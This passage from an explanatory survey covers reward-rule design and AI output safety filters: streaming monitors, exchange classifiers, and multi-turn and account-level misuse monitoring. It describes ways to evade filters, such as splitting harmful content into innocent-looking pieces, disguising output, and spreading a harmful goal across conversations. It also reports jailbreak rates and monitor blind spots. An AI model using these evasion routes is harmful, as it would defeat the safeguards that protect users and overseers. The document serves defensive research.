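The binary rule does badly largely because it produces many ties. The right order here depends only on how many criteria each reply meets, so the rankings show how well each rule estimates a sum, not whether a sum is the right target. For the same reason, it isn't surprising that the benchmark's official importance weights often didn't help.

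### The case for keeping sums

More elaborate rules don't always improve on a sum. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the rule for combining them. A plain weighted sum picked the better of two replies 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. Grouping the criteria in a hierarchy, changing the weights, or doing both gave between 71.3% and 73.3%. The comparison didn't include a minimum or a gate. It also used existing replies, and a rule that works for those may still fail in training, where the model can learn to exploit it.

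*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did test training. The table shows averages over six benchmarks. The veto is a gate based on hard rules.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum, equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum, shifting weights | 45.7 | 60.0 | 67.9 |

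The sum beat the veto and the minimum by 2.9 to 4.3 points. This seems to conflict with the ProRubric results, in which grouping medical criteria helped. But an occasional failure on an essential point may hardly change a broad average, whereas the physicians' criteria for appropriateness tested for such failures.

The best rule in the table is also a sum. For each criterion, Huang and colleagues estimate how fully the better replies in a group satisfy it, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiply its weight by roughly the square of the shortfall from 1. A criterion at 0.9 keeps a hundredth of its weight and one at 0.5 keeps a quarter, before the weights are rescaled to restore their total. In one example, a user asked for first-person role play. A sum with fixed weights ranked a fluent reply highly even though it wasn't in the first person, while the shifting weights favoured a reply that was.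 High scores on some criteria can still compensate for low scores on others, but easy criteria can compensate for much less once the model reliably satisfies them.

Sums are also easy to inspect, because a developer can list the points that a reply gained or lost on each criterion and see why it beat another. They give partial credit too, so a model that fails most criteria can still learn from meeting one more. Under a gate, the model may get 0 for every attempt and learn nothing until it happens to pass.

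For some requests, a sum better reflects what the user wants. A parent who asks for twenty things to do with small children on a rainy afternoon can skip the bad ideas and use the rest. With a minimum, the whole list would score only as well as its worst idea, and with a product, every mediocre idea would lower the list's score.

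## Can a filter judge a response piece by piece?

Most output filters judge a reply roughly by its worst part, though that standard is too harsh for a list of rainy-afternoon activities. One harmful passage is enough to block a reply, however useful the rest is. Filters also often have to decide before the reply is finished, because chatbots usually *stream* their replies, showing each word as the model writes it. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that a developer whose filter needs the complete text can either hold the reply back until the filter has read it or show text that the filter hasn't cleared.

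Waiting for the full reply before checking it delays the user far more than the check itself. In the timing estimates in *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an average reply has 160 tokens and one check takes 36 milliseconds. If the model writes 40 tokens a second, the user waits just over 4 seconds for the first word, and nearly all of that is writing time.

### Segment, prefix or exchange

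A filter can read a segment alone, the prefix (everything the model has written so far), or the exchange, which also includes what the user wrote. "Give the rest to the dog" looks harmless on its own. If the reply's previous sentence mentions dark chocolate, the filter can detect the danger from the prefix. If only the user mentioned the chocolate, the filter has to read the exchange.

None of these includes the text still to come, a limitation that *FreoStream* (2026) points out in streaming filters. Take the reply that recommends grapefruit juice, then simvastatin, and then adds "Skip the juice if you take simvastatin." After each sentence, the reply so far is worth 2, −3 and 4. Suppose a filter blocks anything worth less than 0:

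| Reply | Each sentence alone | Every prefix | Finished reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice, tablet | Passes (2, 4) | Blocks at −3 | Blocks (−3) |
| Juice, tablet, warning | Passes (2, 4, 0) | Blocks at −3 | Passes (4) |

Only the filter that waits for the end is right both times. If the model put the warning before the tablet sentence, the values would be 2, 2 and 4, and the prefix filter would also pass the reply.

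Stopping a streamed reply also leaves the user with the text already on the screen. If the filter checks each sentence before it appears, the user sees only the juice sentence, which is worth 2. If it checks each sentence afterwards, the user has already read the advice to take both by the time the reply stops.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

In June 2025, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, presented a filter designed for unfinished replies, the Streaming Content Monitor. It reads the request and the reply so far, and gives each new token a score from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. To train it, they built a data set called FineHarm, with a label for every word:

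1. They collected 43,628 replies labelled as harmful or benign. Most came from an existing data set. A model without the usual safety training wrote the others, and three automatic moderation services voted on the labels.
2. A language model split each reply into sentences and labelled each sentence as harmful or harmless.
3. They kept a harmful reply only if it had at least one harmful sentence, and a benign reply only if it had none.
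4. In each harmful sentence, they labelled the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful.

The last step is crude. If the model marks "Nobody from that village deserves a job" as harmful, "village" and "job" both get a harmful label. But the same words are harmless elsewhere in the data, so the monitor can't do well by giving each word a fixed score.

Li and colleagues assume that harmful tokens occur only in harmful responses. Step 3 makes this true of the labels. They also add a penalty during training:

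penalty = −log(1 − h + h × m)

Here h is the model's probability that the complete reply is harmful, and m is the highest score of any token. If h is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, the penalty is about 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.09. If h is 0, there is no penalty whatever m is, so the formula enforces the converse of the stated assumption, that a harmful reply must contain a harmful token. Together, the labels and the penalty train the monitor to classify a reply as harmful exactly when at least one of its tokens is harmful.

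The monitor stops a reply once k tokens have scored above a threshold. The largest version uses a k of 4 and a threshold of 0.7. This rule is a sum because each token above the threshold adds 1, and no later token can subtract. Longer replies are therefore more likely to be stopped by mistake. With k at 4, if the monitor wrongly flagged one harmless token in a thousand, independently of the others, it would stop about 2% of harmless replies with 1,000 tokens but 57% of those with 4,000. Raising k from 1 to 10 increased the share of stopped replies that were harmful from about 84% to 98%, but reduced the share of harmful replies that were stopped from about 99% to 91%.

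The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign replies. The middle column gives the scores for a filter trained on complete replies and tested on unfinished ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Filter reads complete replies | Same filter, unfinished replies | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| 1.5 billion | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
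| 7 billion | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

At the two smaller sizes, the monitor nearly matches a filter that reads the complete reply. It does better than the filter at the largest size, but this may be partly because the 7-billion-parameter filter does worse on complete replies than the smaller filters do.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens, though it has to read benign replies to the end. It could stop this early partly because harm usually appears early in the data. In harmful replies to harmful requests, 46% of the sentences are labeled harmful, and harmful words are spread fairly evenly throughout. A filter that has read only the first 18% of a reply can't detect harm in the last sentence, though it might predict it.

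### The replies that FineHarm left out

Step 3 removed every reply whose sentence labels conflicted with its overall label:

| Overall label | Collected | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 14,064 | 12,837 | 1,227 (9%) |
| Benign | 29,564 | 16,245 | 13,319 (45%) |

Li and colleagues report the first two columns. The last column is calculated from those two and assumes that step 3 caused the whole drop, because the paper and its appendices describe no other filtering.

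If the labels are right, the dropped replies are those whose overall label doesn't match their sentences: 1,227 harmful replies without a harmful sentence, and 13,319 benign replies with at least one. The true numbers could be quite different, because a model labeled the sentences and nobody reports checking all the labels by hand. The model was told to mark "harmful or sensitive" sentences, so it could have marked a sensible sentence about drug addiction in a helpful reply. That alone might explain much of the 45%. The model also saw each reply without the user's request. Some of the 1,227 may be like "Yes, that would work", which is harmful only as an answer to certain questions. Others probably have a wrong label on the reply or on one of its sentences.

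Li and colleagues dropped the replies whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label, a third of those they collected, before dividing the data into training, validation and test sets. Dropping them from the training data is reasonable, but the test set has none either, so the scores above 0.95 apply only to replies whose labels agree. Nobody knows how the monitor would do on the dropped replies. It might stop many of the benign ones at the first sensitive sentence.

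### Training without word labels

Labeling each token is expensive, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) adds that the labels are subjective, because a token's harmfulness often depends on distant text. The simplest alternative is to give every token the whole reply's label, but then even "Sure, here is" counts as harmful whenever it begins a harmful reply.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, measured what this does. Their filter starts with copied labels, then uses its own scores from the previous round of training to estimate where the harm begins. For a harmful reply, the new target for a token is

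target = β + (1 − β) × c

where c is the share of the total rise in the score that has happened by that token, and β shrinks from 1 to 0 during training. If a fifth of the rise has happened and β is 0.5, the target is 0.6 instead of 1.

With copied labels throughout, the filter raised 137 false alarms on one benchmark and missed 10 harmful replies. With the refined targets, it raised 38 false alarms and missed 31 harmful replies. When only the score at the last token counted, the F1 was 92.7 with copied labels and 93.7 with refined targets. The gap was much larger when any prefix could trigger the filter (87.7 against 93.6). Checking every token made a request take about 12% longer.

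Wei and colleagues also penalize the filter during training if its score falls as the reply continues, which discourages it from learning that a later warning can make earlier advice safe. The penalty hardly changed the results, perhaps because the benchmark has few replies where a later warning could do this.

A sentence gives a filter more meaning to judge than a token does. In the *SentGuard* tests, the filter WildGuard-7B had a high F1 score (95.4) on complete replies, but it flagged 45% of the safe replies in the same benchmark before they ended. Yu and colleagues trained their own filter on replies cut off after various sentences. Across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe ones.

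It also checks each sentence while the model writes the next, and the user sees only sentences that have passed. At ordinary writing speeds, this adds only 36 milliseconds to a reply with 16 checks, because the model takes longer to write a sentence than the filter takes to check one. Pausing the model for each check would add 576 milliseconds.

Tests of how early a filter catches harm may be too easy. Kavumba and colleagues' filter scores a partial reply by predicting how harmful the finished reply will be. It stopped 92.6% of 813 harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence, but in 91% of the replies that was the opening sentence. The test therefore provides little evidence about replies that begin harmlessly, where a filter most needs to connect several sentences.

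### Reading outputs with their inputs

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters named for a written "constitution" that lists what they should allow and block. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used two separate classifiers. One read the user's input, and the other read the model's output as it streamed, without the input. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this design cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

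Further testing found two ways attackers could exploit a filter that judges parts separately. They could spread harmful content across innocent-looking pieces, or have the model disguise its output so that only someone who had read the input would understand it.

In January 2026, Anthropic described a replacement in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tried a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the output together with the input. To reduce computation, they then had a less computationally demanding classifier screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones. The final version uses a *probe* as the first stage, which is a simple formula applied to the internal activity of the model writing the reply. The table gives the computation each version needs relative to the older design. A serious vulnerability is a jailbreak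 that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

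Reading both sides of the exchange roughly halved the rate at which testers found vulnerabilities, and also halved refusals. A stricter cut-off would have reduced vulnerabilities but increased refusals, so the improvement seems to come from more accurate classification. The evidence on vulnerabilities is thin, though. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the exchange classifier. If the two designs were equally vulnerable, we would expect about 4 in the second test, and chance would produce 2 or fewer about a fifth of the time.

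The final version adds only about 1% to the computation used by one of Anthropic's larger models. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. This weighted sum combines two scores for the same exchange, and neither score requires splitting the text into parts.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% in 2025. The rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% in the table.

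Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with only one label per exchange, so they also faced the problem of copied labels. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared beginning towards 50%, although the beginning is harmless. To prevent this, they give each position a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's own harm score. A position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can treat a harmless beginning as harmless with almost no increase in training loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word isn't enough to flag a reply.

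### Conversations

An exchange can itself be part of a longer conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open models on two harmful requests. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled each reply. The share labelled safe fell from 85–100% for the first reply to 38–61% for the sixth and 15–44% for the fifty-first.

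That shows how much a test of first replies can miss. It is weaker evidence that filters need to judge whole conversations, because the classifier labelled the unsafe replies one at a time, so a filter that checked every reply might have caught them.

A study of companion chatbots provides better evidence that context is needed. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested the app Replika with nine simulated users, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress. The study judged each of Replika's 1,674 replies in light of the previous message and the situation, and found 15.2% harmful. Many of these replies endorsed or normalized something dangerous. "That sounds like a good plan" would be kind after "I'm going to phone my sister" but harmful after "I'm going to skip dinner again." A filter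 that checks only the app's replies would have the same six words to go on in both cases. The simulated users were deliberately placed in risky situations, so 15.2% isn't an estimate for ordinary use.

For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules for chatbots, such as not flattering users unprompted and not presenting themselves as a replacement for human relationships. Among real conversations with ChatGPT, they found 229 in which the first reply followed the rules and a later one broke them. When they tested 26 newer models, violations were more common in these conversations than in replies to opening messages. They selected the 229 because a later reply broke the rules, so the number doesn't show how often that happens. They also left out rules about excessive notifications and time limits, because a single reply can't show whether an app follows them.

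A filter that reads more of a conversation may still react too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitors on transcripts of AI agents, including some in which a user splits a harmful task into requests that look innocent. Some monitors saw only the agent's latest message, and others saw everything so far. The monitors that judged the agent's actions usually separated harmful transcripts from harmless ones. For split tasks, they gave a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random harmless one 95% of the time. But every monitor was poor at raising its first alarm in the right place, between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. An alarm after the task is complete can't recall data that the agent has already sent. The paper also cites research in which monitors often did better when they saw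 less, so a longer transcript can also make a monitor less accurate.

### Accounts

A filter that has no memory of earlier conversations will pass all three clues to a child's hidden presents if each arrives in a separate conversation. *Magnet* (2026) makes this argument about serious misuse. In its experiments, checks on single conversations failed when the harmful goal was spread across several, and it recommends tracking what a user has obtained from the system over time.

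Nobody can reread every conversation for each new message, so account-level monitoring usually relies on summaries. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested a method from Anthropic in which a model summarizes each interaction and then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. The method detected harmful computer tasks more often than reading the agent's actions and reasoning directly, and the improvement was larger for the newer of the two monitoring models. Tests on computer tasks don't show how well the method works on months of ordinary conversation.

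Adding up a filter's past alarms would take much less computation, but it would work badly. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless replies, and a harmless user gets 1,000 replies a year. If the errors are independent, that user has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer who suspended accounts after one alarm would lose many innocent users, and the parent who wants to keep the presents secret would get no warning.

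### Missed harm, wrongful blocks, delay and privacy

Even an accurate filter makes mostly wrongful blocks when harm is rare. Suppose that 1 reply in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest. Out of a million replies, it blocks 95 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones. At the *SentGuard* rate of 7.4%, it would block about 74,000 harmless replies. (The rate on everyday traffic would probably be lower, because safety benchmarks concentrate on sensitive subjects.)

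Accepting 500 wrongful blocks to get 95 correct ones is probably justified if the 95 blocked responses would have helped someone make a weapon, but probably not if they contained mild insults. A wrongful block can also do harm, for example by cutting off first-aid instructions halfway through.

The length of the delay can also depend on the subject. A developer could stream a bedtime story without delay, hold back one sentence at a time for most advice, and wait for the complete reply when someone asks about combining medicines. A four-second wait matters little to a person deciding which tablets to take tonight, and it lets the filter check whether the reply includes the warning.

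Privacy limits how far the same approach can go. An exchange classifier reads text the system is already processing, but an account-level monitor needs a record kept for weeks or months. Juneja and Lomidze had to simulate their users partly because real conversations with companion apps are so private that researchers can rarely get them. The people whose long-term use might be most worrying have often confided the most.

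Keeping only summaries would expose less, but a model that summarizes one conversation at a time has to decide which details matter before it has seen the other conversations. If it records an order for cold-weather clothing as "ordered clothing", nobody can later connect the order with the cancelled leave and the ferry.
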